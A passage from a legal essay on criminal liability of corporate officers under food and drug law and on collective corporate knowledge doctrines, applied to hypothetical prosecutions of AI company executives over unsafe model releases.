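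Treating negligence as part of the crime also fits awkwardly with how the DeCosters were sentenced. If negligence is an element, a defendant who contests it is entitled to have a jury decide it beyond reasonable doubt. A judge found the DeCosters negligent at sentencing, on a lower standard of proof, after they had pleaded guilty, admitting authority but denying knowledge. Gruender noted that they had agreed to be sentenced this way and had not pursued the jury argument on appeal. A future defendant who goes to trial could ask for the instruction on negligence that Park's jury never received.

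Another reply is that an officer can be fairly punished without being to blame because she chose the job, but that choice does little to justify strict liability. Murphy relied on Burger's point in *Park* that people who voluntarily take authority owe the public vigilance. Agreeing to be vigilant, however, is different from agreeing to go to prison if vigilance fails. A surgeon accepts a demanding standard of care without accepting a jail term for every patient who dies. An officer's choice does justify expecting more of her than of a worker in the barns. That is an argument about how much care counts as reasonable, so it strengthens the case for Gruender's negligence standard.

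Murphy also cited a 1943 decision about another company president who had served three months for shipping bad eggs. The judges in that case thought enforcement would be difficult or impossible if prosecutors had to prove guilty knowledge. That may be true, and it explains why the government would want the rule, but it doesn't settle whether the people convicted under it deserve prison.

Sepinwall rejects both the remaining premise, that blame requires a culpable state of mind or conduct, and the defence based on consent. She starts with the hedge fund SAC, which prosecutors charged with insider trading in 2013 without charging its founder and sole owner, Steven Cohen. The *Wall Street Journal* asked whether somebody who isn't a criminal can run a criminal enterprise. Sepinwall asked instead whether the leader of an enterprise that has committed a crime must be a criminal too. She answers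 that, at least in some cases, the leader should be prosecuted and punished. She argues that corporate crimes have a collective side that a search for individual culprits misses, and that responsibility for them can extend to whoever held a prominent position at the time.

The DeCosters would easily meet Sepinwall's conditions. Their company had admitted serious crimes, and people would have credited Jack if it had prospered. Her account also explains why Jack's plea of ignorance is so unappealing, since he owned the farms. But her requirement that the punishment match the blame creates a problem. Suppose two owners run identical companies, one conscientiously and one carelessly, and an employee at each bribes an inspector. If the careless owner deserves the longer sentence, then blame depends on fault, where Sepinwall wanted it to depend on position. If both deserve the same sentence, the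 conscientious owner goes to prison for having been in charge.

The fairness objection therefore succeeds against the strict version of the doctrine, which Murphy's second answer would allow. It does not help the DeCosters much, because they had years of bad test results and a remedy they had already used elsewhere.

### Penalties outside the sentence

Murphy's second answer depended on the penalty being small, and she noted that there were no further civil sanctions against the DeCosters in the record. Other officers have faced such sanctions.

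In 2007 Purdue Frederick, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty after fraudulently marketing the painkiller as less addictive and less open to abuse. Three of its senior officers, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. According to Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius*, a summary of a later ruling in the litigation, they admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the misbranding and failed to do so over five and a half years. Nobody proved that they knew about the misbranding. The judge called the question of prison a close one and gave them probation, as their plea agreements provided. They also agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million.

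The Department of Health and Human Services then excluded all three from federal health programmes such as Medicare for 20 years, later reduced to 12. An excluded person cannot readily work for a business that depends on those programmes, so for men late in their careers the exclusion was close to a lifetime ban from the drug industry.

The officers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, ruled in July 2012. The statute allowed exclusion after a misdemeanour conviction relating to fraud, and the officers argued that their convictions had required no proof of fraud. The judges held that exclusion is permitted if the conduct behind the conviction is "factually related to fraud", in the words that Mondaq quotes from the decision, and that the company's fraudulent marketing was enough. *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder,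 2012) explains that the judges also found the 12-year term arbitrary, because the department had not given a reasoned explanation for its length, and sent the case back. The law firm Mintz (2012) still considered the ruling a win for the government, which kept the power to exclude and got another chance to justify the term.

The officers also argued that, under due process, a crime without a guilty mind should not end a career. The judges answered that exclusion is not a criminal punishment and that the government may refuse to deal with executives who could have prevented a fraud against it. Taken alone, this is reasonable, since a government needs less evidence to stop doing business with someone than to jail him. But the judges in *DeCoster* considered only whether a three-month sentence was small, and the judges reviewing the exclusion did not count it as a sentence at all. An officer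 who was both jailed and excluded could reasonably object that neither court had considered the total.

For an AI executive, the closest equivalent would be debarment from government contracts. Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012) also treats the Purdue ruling as a guide to debarment, and concludes that agencies have wide but limited discretion over how long a ban lasts. An officer of a company that sells models to federal departments might fear such a ban more than a short prison sentence.

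### When experts cannot predict the failure

Suppose Congress made it an offence to release an unsafe model and applied the *Park* test. An officer charged under that law would probably argue that nobody could have known what the model would do.

Egg producers face a similar problem, because they cannot tell by looking which eggs are infected, and barn tests can miss infection. The FDA found that eight Quality Egg barns had produced infected eggs despite clean test results. But the DeCosters had good reason to think that some of their eggs were infected, and they could have measured how many. Similarly, an AI company often cannot predict which request will get past a filter, but its testers can try thousands and count how many succeed. An officer who knows roughly what will go wrong and how often cannot excuse himself by saying that he could not predict the particular case.

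In the release example, D never heard of A's finding, which makes D a more sympathetic defendant than the DeCosters, who both saw the bad results as they came in. On Gruender's reading, a jury would have to decide whether a reasonable vice-president would have released a voice-cloning model based on a list of passed tests. E's position depends on facts the example leaves out. Bennett held the atmosphere at Quality Egg against the DeCosters, so a prosecutor would want to know whether the testers felt able to ask E for more time.

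An officer whose model fails in a way that no expert had thought to test for is harder to judge. He was not negligent in missing that particular failure. A prosecutor might say that he was at fault earlier, when he approved a model that he knew nobody fully understood. This argument has some force, since he agreed to the risk and the people who bear it did not. But recklessness requires seeing a substantial risk, and knowing that one's knowledge is incomplete is not the same thing. New drugs also reach patients with some of their effects unknown. If accepting an unknown risk were always a fault, it would be a fault to release any new kind of model for the first time.

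Whether the officer was at fault should depend on what he could have done about the uncertainty. The DeCosters could have tested their eggs, as they had once before, or kept suspect eggs off the market. An officer releasing a model can ask for more tests, start with a small group of users or delay the riskiest features. The worse the plausible harm, the more of these precautions a reasonable person would take before release. The lack of a law requiring a particular test would not necessarily protect him, since Bennett and Murphy both counted the missing egg tests against the DeCosters for a period when no rule required them.

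A jury would still need a standard of reasonable care to judge him against. In Iowa that standard was easy to find, because the same family had already solved the same problem in Maine. For AI, the nearest substitute may be the company's own history. If it ran a full set of tests on its last model and dropped half of them this time to meet a deadline, jurors could infer that it failed to take reasonable care. A company building the first model of its kind has no such history, and its experts may be able to testify truthfully that nobody knew of a better way.

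An officer who could not predict a model's failure could still have refused to release it, so he was not powerless in the sense *Park* requires. If he took every reasonable precaution against a failure nobody foresaw, he would be innocent under Gruender's reading and guilty under the strict one. Judges have been able to avoid choosing between those readings partly because food cases so often involve visible filth and ignored warnings. Avoiding the choice would be much harder in cases about new AI models.

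An officer's power to correct a violation also depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, an officer can withdraw it within hours, faster than a company can recall eggs. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall the copies. An officer who approved such a release would gain little by arguing that he was powerless afterwards, because he gave up the power himself.

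## How often officers are prosecuted: food, drug and device cases since the 1980s

The DeCosters' three months in prison alarmed food and drug companies, but federal prosecutors seldom bring cases like theirs. Bill Marler, a personal injury lawyer who has sued food companies for more than thirty years, has tried to count such cases. In a 2026 post on the Marler Blog, he lists 18 federal criminal cases over food in about forty years and 12 people who went to prison.

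Marler favors more prosecutions. He represents people with food poisoning, founded the website Food Safety News, and wrote his post to urge Attorney General Todd Blanche to prosecute more. But his entries match government records where both cover the same cases. The Department of Justice's *Delaware Cheese Company Pleads Guilty to Food Adulteration Charge* confirms the $100,000 fine he lists for Roos Foods, and the FDA's index of Justice Department announcements includes the cases he lists for 2024.

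Marler's total is too low because it omits three cases. The FDA's index includes a wholesaler that pleaded guilty in 2023 to smuggling tainted eel. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a 2025 felony plea by Able Groupe, which had imported infant formula under false descriptions. The Department of Justice announced a misdemeanour plea by Michelle Myrter, a Castle Cheese executive, as a responsible corporate officer. These cases bring the total to at least 21, which is still very few for an industry of this size. Marler's comparison with the 48 million Americans who get food poisoning each year proves little, because most of those illnesses involve no crime.

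### Does lying matter more than harm?

An FDCA misdemeanour becomes a felony if the defendant already has an FDCA conviction or intended to defraud or mislead. The number of people who fall ill makes no difference to this. Marler thinks that punishment follows the same line in practice, and that what matters is whether a prosecutor can prove somebody lied. These are some of the cases he relies on:

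| Company and product | Reported harm | Evidence against the individual | Result for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Farms, melons | 33 deaths | None that the two owners knew of the contamination | Five years' probation each, starting with six months of home detention |
| Blue Bell, ice cream | 3 deaths | Alleged concealment by the president, which prosecutors failed to prove | $100,000 fine for a misdemeanour |
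| Vulto Creamery, cheese | 2 deaths | Repeated positive tests at the founder's plant | Three years' probation and a $100,000 fine |
| Peanut Corporation of America, peanut products | 9 deaths | Emails about shipping products known to have tested positive | 28 years in prison for Stewart Parnell |
| Oasis Brands, cheese | 1 death | A promise to the FDA to stop shipping, which he broke | 15 months in prison for Christian Rivas |
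| Quality Poultry and Seafood, fish | None | Cheap imported fish sold as local species | 8 months in prison for the sales manager |

The Jensen case is the clearest use of the *Park* doctrine in the table, because the brothers pleaded guilty to six misdemeanours without any evidence that they knew their melons were contaminated. Marler's earlier list, in Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2026), wrongly stated that they knew, and he has since corrected it.

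The Blue Bell case shows how much the outcome of a prosecution can depend on what prosecutors must prove. They charged Paul Kruse, the company's former president, with seven felonies for allegedly hiding what the company knew. His trial in 2022 ended without a verdict, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. The next year, prosecutors dropped the felonies in return for a guilty plea to one misdemeanour that required no proof of intent.

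The people who went to prison mostly fit Marler's theory. Ten of the twelve were convicted in cases built on deception: five from Peanut Corporation, three from a slaughterhouse where workers cut "condemned" stamps out of carcasses, and one each from Oasis and Quality Poultry. (The slaughterhouse convictions came under the meat inspection laws, not the FDCA.) The other two are the DeCosters, whose employees had lied, though nobody proved that either DeCoster had.

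At least eight people on the list were convicted of the FDCA misdemeanour and nothing more serious. As far as the public record shows, only the DeCosters went to prison. It is unclear whether Ravi Chermala, a quality director at the company that made contaminated Honey Smacks cereal, also did, because nobody announced his sentence.

Harm matters more than Marler allows. Thirteen of his 18 cases followed reported illness, so outbreaks seem to prompt most prosecutions. Among defendants who lied, sentences also rose with the harm, from eight months for mislabelled fish to 28 years for Parnell. The sample is small, and Parnell was convicted of many more crimes, including mail and wire fraud. Still, the nine deaths in his case probably lengthened his sentence.

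Marler's theory does not explain company fines. Family Dollar, a discount chain, paid $41.675 million over a warehouse where fumigation killed 1,270 rodents. Nobody reported falling ill, and the company pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour that required no intent. As Marler explains, the large fines come from a rule that lets a court fine a company twice the gain or loss from the offence, so the size of the business matters.

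### Drug and device executives

In 2020 Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of Indivior, pleaded guilty to the FDCA misdemeanour. His subordinates had given the Massachusetts Medicaid programme misleading safety information about Suboxone, the company's treatment for opioid addiction. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison. Marler writes that, so far as the public record shows, nobody has gone to prison on the *Park* theory since the DeCosters. Thaxter's case shows that this is wrong for drugs, though it may be right for food.

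Earlier, in 2011, a judge in Philadelphia imprisoned four executives of Synthes, a maker of orthopaedic devices, for five to nine months. All four had pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. Synthes had tested a bone cement on spinal patients without the FDA's permission, and three patients died during surgery. In 2007, the Purdue officers received probation for the same type of offence.

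Other device executives have avoided prison. In 2016 a jury convicted two former Acclarent executives, William Facteau and Patrick Fabian, of misdemeanour adulteration and misbranding but acquitted them of felony misbranding, conspiracy and wire fraud (Judge Burroughs, *Memorandum and Order Denying Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*). They were fined but not imprisoned (Medtech Insight, *Fines, But No Prison Time For Ex-Acclarent Execs*). The jurors evidently distinguished between breaking the device rules and lying about it, as the FDCA requires.

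Cases against officers of established manufacturers are a small part of criminal enforcement under the FDCA. The FDA's index for 2023 to early 2026 lists far more cases against nurses who tampered with painkillers, people who sold counterfeit pills and doctors who used unapproved products. Small sellers can receive long sentences. A brother and sister who sold unapproved drugs with intent to defraud received terms of 70 and 16 months (Federighi, 2026, *Illinois Man and Indiana Woman Sentenced*). The brother had also pleaded guilty to illegal importing.

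### Magellan Diagnostics

The most useful recent case for AI companies is that of Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company that made devices for measuring lead in blood. Lead can cause permanent damage, especially in young children, and a falsely low result can leave a child exposed to it. One of the company's devices, LeadCare II, was used for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 through 2017.

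According to the Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*, the company learned in June 2013 that its newer device, LeadCare Ultra, could report too little lead in blood drawn from a vein. Magellan was seeking FDA clearance for the device at the time. It began selling the device late that year without telling customers or the FDA about the problem.

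Customers discovered the fault for themselves in August 2014. FDA rules required a report within 30 days, but Magellan did not send one until April 2015. In the meantime it advised customers to wait 24 hours before testing a sample, which contradicted the instructions the FDA had approved. Its tests in 2013 had pointed to the same fault in LeadCare II, by far its best-selling device. It told the FDA about that in November 2016.

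Magellan also lied about when it had found the fault. According to the Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*, the company admitted telling customers that it had only recently identified the fault and had not seen it in trials before the launch. In 2017 the FDA asked when the company had first found the fault, and Magellan sent a timeline that left out its 2013 studies.

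In April 2023 prosecutors charged three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics: Amy Winslow, the chief executive; Hossein Maleknia, the chief operating officer; and Reba Daoust, the director of quality assurance and regulatory affairs. The Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Charged with Conspiracy* sets out a possible motive. Winslow and Maleknia were preparing to sell the company, and a fault in LeadCare II could have put the sale at risk. Prosecutors alleged that Winslow told an employee to stop studying the fault because Magellan needed "plausible deniability". Another company bought Magellan for $66 million in March 2016. Winslow then received a bonus of about $2 million, and Maleknia received about $448,000.

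The indictment charged the executives with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to defraud a federal agency. Wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property by deception using electronic communications, carries up to 20 years in prison. The indictment also charged them under the FDCA with selling misbranded devices with intent to defraud or mislead, which carries up to three years.

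In March 2025 Winslow pleaded guilty to one FDCA felony, Maleknia to two, and Daoust to making false statements. Nobody pleaded guilty to the fraud charges. According to Ropes & Gray, the devices were misbranded because Magellan had not sent the FDA the required notice of changes to them or reports of the corrections it was making. Maleknia's second count concerned missing reports of the malfunction itself. The FDCA convictions were therefore for withholding information from the FDA with intent to mislead, not for making an inaccurate device.

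The dispute over fraud continued at sentencing. Prosecutors had agreed to drop the fraud charges against Winslow and recommend a year and a day in prison (Raymond, 2025, *Third Magellan Diagnostics Exec Pleads Guilty Over Lead-Test Device Defect*). They then asked the judge to treat her misbranding offence as equivalent to fraud. Her lawyers accused them of trying to "shoehorn" in allegations they had never proved (Manganis, 2025, *Feds, Ex-Magellan CEO Still Split Over Sentencing Factors*).

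None of the three Magellan executives went to prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced*. In October 2025 Judge Patti Saris sentenced Winslow to a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and Maleknia to nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine. In November she sentenced Daoust to a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine. The company had already pleaded guilty to two FDCA misdemeanours and agreed to pay $42 million, and prosecutors had put a felony fraud conspiracy charge on hold under a deferred prosecution agreement.

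Prosecutors did not need the *Park* doctrine in this case, because Winslow and Maleknia admitted felonies that required intent and Daoust admitted lying. Steven Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, is therefore misleading when he presents the prosecutions as an application of the doctrine (Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*). The case is also a problem for Marler's theory, because Magellan's executives served less time in prison than the man who mislabelled fish, even though they concealed a fault that gave thousands of patients falsely low results.

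### From a hidden defect to hidden test results

If an AI company concealed a bad test result, the case could closely resemble Magellan's. The company would have found a danger in its own testing, released the product, received complaints and then misled people about what it had known. The food cases are less similar because they usually involve a company that failed to look for contamination or remove it, while an AI company may have tested carefully and concealed what it found.

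A concealment case also avoids the hardest question about a deployment decision, which is how safe a model has to be. Jurors can compare what the company's testers found with what the company told other people. A company can't excuse misreporting what a model has already done on the ground that nobody can predict everything it will do.

Prosecutors have brought similar cases over falsified tests and approvals. According to Ropes & Gray, prosecutors alleged that a Kimberly-Clark employee conducted fraudulent testing on surgical gowns to avoid notifying the FDA of a change. In 2025 the company agreed to pay about $40.4 million, and prosecutors deferred felony charges. Peter Stoll, a regulatory affairs specialist at the device maker Aesculap, forged FDA clearance letters and received a year in prison. He was much less senior than Winslow but received a harsher sentence, perhaps because a forged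 letter is easier to prove and harder to explain than a late report.

The FDCA convictions at Magellan would be hard to repeat against the maker of a general-purpose voice model because they depended on specific duties to tell the FDA about malfunctions and changes. A prosecutor would need a similar reporting duty in another law.

The fraud charges would be easier to apply to AI models because wire fraud can involve any product. If a company told paying customers that its voice model had passed tests it had failed, prosecutors could allege that it took their money by deception. But the victims of that crime would be the customers, not the people who later received extortion calls. The Magellan case also doesn't show that a jury would have convicted on the fraud charges, because prosecutors dropped them in exchange for guilty pleas.

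The other difficulty is knowledge, because prosecutors said that Winslow and her colleagues knew about the fault themselves. In the release example, A knows about the extortion calls, but D has seen only a summary, and nobody has lied to customers. D would look much more like Winslow if D had read A's finding and then told customers that testing had revealed no such problem. If E had told A to stop testing so that management could deny knowing the results, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of wilful blindness.

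### Federal enforcement since 2025

On a literal reading, most of the White House's *Executive Order 14294* (May 2025), which opposes strict liability offences, does not apply to the FDCA misdemeanour. Its main provisions cover only agency regulations that people can be prosecuted for breaking, whereas the misdemeanour comes from a statute. One sentence is broader, however, and describes strict liability offences as "generally disfavored". The boundary is also unclear because FDCA cases often depend on regulations.

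The order is much less of an obstacle to a case like Magellan's. It directs prosecutors to focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. It also exempts laws and regulations related to national security or defence, so it might not cover an AI offence that Congress or an agency created on national security grounds. If the exemption did not apply, an agency proposing a strict liability rule for AI would have to submit it for White House review, and the rule's text should specify the state of mind required for each element of the offence.

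Agencies also had to list their criminal regulatory offences within a year, and the order strongly discourages prosecution for any they leave out. The health department (HHS), which includes the FDA, submitted its list on May 8, 2026, with a cover memo by Zorn, its deputy general counsel. The *HHS Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (Zorn, 2026) identifies 26 offences across eight divisions and other units. Marler counts 14 that belong to the FDA, seven of them strict liability offences. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the department's related policy on referring cases to prosecutors is not binding.

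Ropes & Gray expects the order to significantly reduce criminal cases under the FDCA if officials implement it as written. Prosecutors would have less reason to bring misdemeanour charges, and companies would resist pleading guilty to felonies because a felony conviction can lead to mandatory exclusion from government health programmes. Marler fears that most of the companies on his list of outbreak cases would not have been charged under such a policy.

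On September 30, 2025, the Justice Department also dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had supervised civil and criminal enforcement of the FDCA nationally. According to Marler, 23 of the branch's prosecutors moved to a new Health and Safety Unit in the Criminal Division. The Civil Division's new enforcement section can investigate the same crimes, and nobody has published how the two will divide the work. Ropes & Gray warns that local federal prosecutors with less experience of food and drug law may handle more cases, and that decisions may become less consistent.

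That matters for officers because the *Park* doctrine has always relied on prosecutors to choose defendants sensibly. Marler notes that the department's manual used to have sections on *Park* liability and on when to charge a felony. The current version covers when prosecutors should consult Washington but not when they should bring charges, and it still refers them to the branch that no longer exists.

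Criminal cases continue. On May 21, 2026, Abuelito Cheese, a New Jersey company, pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food. The Department of Justice's *New Jersey Manufacturer Pleads Guilty to Distributing Contaminated Food* links its cheese to an outbreak in February 2021 that put at least 13 people in hospital and killed one. The FDA had warned the company the previous June that conditions in its plant favoured the dangerous form of listeria. Marler puts the agreed fine and forfeiture at about $1.15 million. The case shows that prosecutors will still use the misdemeanour against a company, but the announcement names no individual defendant, so the case is little evidence of the risk to officers.

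Individual executives still face charges in drug cases. The Department of Justice's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026) reports that Gary Becker, who owned and ran the Florida company ScriptSourcing, pleaded guilty on October 6 to causing misbranded drugs to enter interstate commerce. The government may be turning to civil remedies for insanitary warehouses, though it was already using civil orders long before 2025 and only two cases suggest a change in policy, which is weak evidence. In September a federal court ordered a warehouse operator to stop distributing food, drugs and other products until it fixed its operations, according to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Gold Star Distribution, Inc* (2026). Two years earlier, Family Dollar had faced a criminal charge for its warehouse.

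## The Bank of New England case: adding up what employees know

Prosecutors could convict Magellan's executives because they could show the executives had hidden something they knew. When no single employee knows enough, a prosecutor needs a way to add up what several employees know. The usual authority for this is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about missing paperwork at a Boston bank. The First Circuit is the federal appeal court for Massachusetts and several of its neighbours.

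### Thirty-one withdrawals

James McDonough was a regular customer at the bank's Prudential branch. On 31 visits between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques made out to cash, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of more than $10,000. Federal rules required the bank to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. It reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

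Failing to report was a crime only if the bank did it wilfully, meaning it knew of the duty and specifically intended to break the law. Each violation was a felony if it was part of a pattern of violations involving more than $100,000 in a year. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. McDonough was acquitted, as were two former head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, whom prosecutors had accused of helping the bank break the law.

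On appeal, the bank argued that the rules did not clearly cover several small cheques. The judges replied that handing over more than $10,000 at once was one transaction, however many cheques the customer used. The case became famous for a different argument, about how the jury should decide what a bank knows.

The trial judge had said that the bank knew anything that any one employee knew in the course of the job, and that it also knew "the totality of what all of the employees know". If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three.

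She also told the jurors that the bank acted wilfully if one of its employees did, or if its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether it had been indifferent, they were to look at how the bank had taught its employees the law, checked on them and responded to information it received.

The bank argued that the instruction on knowledge allowed jurors to convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. The First Circuit judges upheld the instruction as "not only proper but necessary". They wrote that companies "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing duties and operations into small components, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those components. It did not matter, they wrote, whether employees working on one component knew what those working on another were doing.

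That is a fair description of a large company, but it does not address the bank's complaint. This reasoning attributes the same knowledge to a company whether it scattered its information carelessly or on purpose.

The judges relied on earlier cases, several of them about road haulage companies that had broken safety rules. In *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, point out that the haulage cases had three things in common: regulations placed a specific duty on the company, judges read "wilful" loosely enough to include plain indifference to that duty, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard rather than an innocent mistake. Adding up knowledge is less troubling in those conditions, because a company with a legal duty to check something has good reason to bring the facts together.

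### Whether the prosecutors needed the doctrine

Prosecutors could probably have won without adding up what employees knew. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the reporting rules. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If Wong was right, a single employee had the knowledge and the intent, and respondeat superior was enough to convict the bank. Nyquist and colleagues think the appeal judges in effect relied on this.

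Murphy's acquittal complicates that reading, and so does the number of withdrawals, since her choice concerned one and the jury convicted the bank over 31. The appeal judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so they could rely on testimony that the jurors may have doubted. They also reasoned that a jury could find flagrant indifference, because employees had guessed that McDonough was a bookmaker, suspected that he was splitting his cheques to avoid reports, and did not even ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

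Nobody can tell which ground the jurors accepted. On either one, the finding of wilfulness came from people suspecting something and ignoring it, rather than from adding up innocent facts.

The Bank of New England opinion describes one teller at each visit and two head tellers who knew both the reporting limit and that the withdrawals exceeded it. The leading case is therefore a weak precedent for convicting a company whose employees are all innocent. Later accounts sometimes miss this. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) states that different tellers cashed the cheques separately and that no employee knew both facts, which would have been a much better test of the doctrine.

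### Collective knowledge and collective intent

Nyquist and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowing and intending with an example. One employee certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Another employee knows of a conflict but doesn't know about the certification. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knows both that it made the statement and that the statement was false. Collective intent is the further claim that the company therefore lied knowingly and wilfully, although neither employee did.

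Judges have mostly refused to take that further step. In *LBS Bank* (1990), a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge can be added together but wrote that "specific intent cannot be aggregated similarly". In *Westinghouse Savannah River* (2003), which involved facts much like those of the example, the Fourth Circuit refused to let jurors find a guilty state of mind by "cobbling together" pieces of innocent knowledge. In *Science Applications International* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected collective knowledge even as proof that a contractor had acted knowingly.

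The Westinghouse and Science Applications cases were civil claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money, so they do not settle how a criminal court should decide. But if adding up innocent fragments of knowledge is too loose a basis for damages, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a conviction.

Both courts also worried that companies would try to escape liability by dividing knowledge among employees. The Westinghouse judges would not require one employee to hold all the guilty knowledge, because companies would then set up separate offices that only signed certificates. The Science Applications judges accepted that a contractor may be acting with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if its own structure kept it from learning that its claims were false.

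Sources disagree about how much support the doctrine still has. Diamantis finds that most federal appeal courts are unfriendly to it and that only one court has clearly endorsed it since 1987. But in 2015 the judge in the Pacific Gas and Electric pipeline prosecution wrote of "ample persuasive precedent" for using it to prove that a company acted knowingly.

Massachusetts has the clearest rule. According to Nyquist and colleagues, its courts add up employees' knowledge when a crime requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness. In 2022 the courts used this rule to find probable cause that a company had knowingly violated a labour trafficking law. Excluding recklessness matters for deployment decisions because recklessness is the most natural charge against a company that released a risky model. If five employees each held one piece of the evidence, none of them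 may have seen the risk, and the courts would not combine their knowledge to prove recklessness.

### The English refusal

In March 1987, three months before the Boston ruling, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. English judges considering the inquest that year refused to add together different people's failings to make a manslaughter case against the operator. Diamantis cites their ruling as an example of negligence spread thinly across many employees, but mistakenly calls it an acquittal. A later prosecution of the operator ended in acquittal.

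The Court of Appeal took the same view in *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, another manslaughter case, and rejected the suggestion that aggregation had "any proper role to play" (Sarch 2024, *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*). Parliament changed the law of corporate manslaughter in 2007, and jurors may now consider whether attitudes, policies or accepted practices in an organisation encouraged the failure that killed someone.

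Negligence was a good place to start, because jurors can judge how an organisation was run without deciding what anyone in it was thinking. That solution is harder to apply to a crime that requires knowledge.

### Aggregation only where managers blocked information

Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at the University of Surrey, would keep the doctrine but only for companies whose managers culpably interfered with the flow of information. He imagines an oil company that sends a regulator a false report on a plant's emissions. Alice knows that the report can be true only if a second fact is true, and Betty, who works in another team, knows that the second fact is false. They never share what they know, so nobody realises that the report is false.

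Sarch would not add up what the two teams knew if they had no reason to work together. He would do so if managers had separated teams that normally collaborate because such teams tended to uncover expensive legal problems. In his example, the managers move the teams into different buildings, overload one with other work and send out confusing instructions for finding data. The managers are not wilfully blind in the usual sense, since they suspect nothing about this particular report, but they have made it less likely that anyone will discover such problems.

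His rule would let a court attribute knowledge to the company if three conditions are met:

1. Senior managers, acting for the company, interfered with the proper flow of information.
2. They intended to help the company avoid criminal liability, or were aware that they were doing so.
3. They knew or should have known that, without the interference, they or somebody else in the company would very probably have had the knowledge.

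Only the company could be convicted on this basis. Sarch argues that a company whose managers arrange for it not to know something can be as blameworthy as one that knows. This is also the usual reason for treating wilful blindness as knowledge.

This answers the Boston bank's complaint, because disorganization alone would no longer be enough. But the second condition is hard to reconcile with another part of Sarch's argument. He opposes a new crime for individual managers who stop others from learning things in order to avoid liability, partly because a court would have to investigate their personal reasons and nobody could tell in advance what conduct was criminal. His own rule would require much the same investigation, though the problem is smaller because awareness is easier to prove than purpose and no individual would be convicted.

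The word "proper" causes more trouble. Managers can interfere with a flow of information only if one exists or plainly ought to. A company that never connected its testers to its executives might therefore escape liability, while one that built a good channel and later weakened it would be exposed. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an essay based on the study of how large organisations regulate themselves, offers a test that depends less on managers' intentions. It would allow a collective knowledge instruction when a company's internal regulatory systems are too weak to operate with the complexity the law requires. This test works only where the law requires something of those systems.

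### Effort and obviousness

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, begins with the difference between information and knowledge. A person who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information she needs to work out whether she has five dollars, but she does not know until she does the sum. (She has $4.94.)

Suppose tellers at two branches of a bank each pay the same customer $5,500, and a third employee knows that the bank must report payments over $10,000. Adding up what they know produces three separate facts. To conclude that the bank must file a report, somebody has to notice that the customer is the same, add the payments and compare the total with $10,000.

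Diamantis argues that judges who apply the doctrine credit companies with such conclusions as well as with the facts. Without some limit, a company would know everything that follows logically from anything that any of its employees knows. He would set the limit by two factors:

- **Effort** is what it would cost the company to design and run a system that brought the facts together and put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion.
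- **Obviousness** is the share of comparable companies, judged by size, industry and similar features, whose systems would have produced that conclusion.

A court should be more willing to say that a company knew a conclusion the more obvious that conclusion is and the less effort it takes to reach. Diamantis wants a higher threshold than in an ordinary negligence case. The conclusion should be relatively effortless for the company, and a large majority of its peers should have been able to reach it.

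The test adapts well to different companies, and it would become stricter as compliance software became cheaper. Diamantis concedes that it would require expert witnesses and make verdicts harder to predict. Oddly, the effort factor helps excuse ignorance at badly run companies with primitive systems, because they would have to spend more to draw a given conclusion. Obviousness counts against such a company only if its peers do better, so when a whole industry neglects a risk, every company in it has an excuse. Diamantis relies on regulators, prosecutors and Congress to raise the industry's standards.

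A more basic objection is that a company that fails to draw an obvious conclusion still does not know it. Diamantis replies that the criminal law already treats some other states of mind, such as wilful blindness, as equivalent to knowledge. But a wilfully blind person suspects the truth, whereas a company could meet his test even if nobody in it suspected anything. That looks more like gross negligence. A legislature that wants to punish gross negligence can do so expressly and set a lower penalty.

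### The three versions and the release example

None of these versions establishes the intent needed to convict the company of the user's fraud. To compare them, suppose a statute made it a crime to release a model while knowing that testing had revealed a serious danger.

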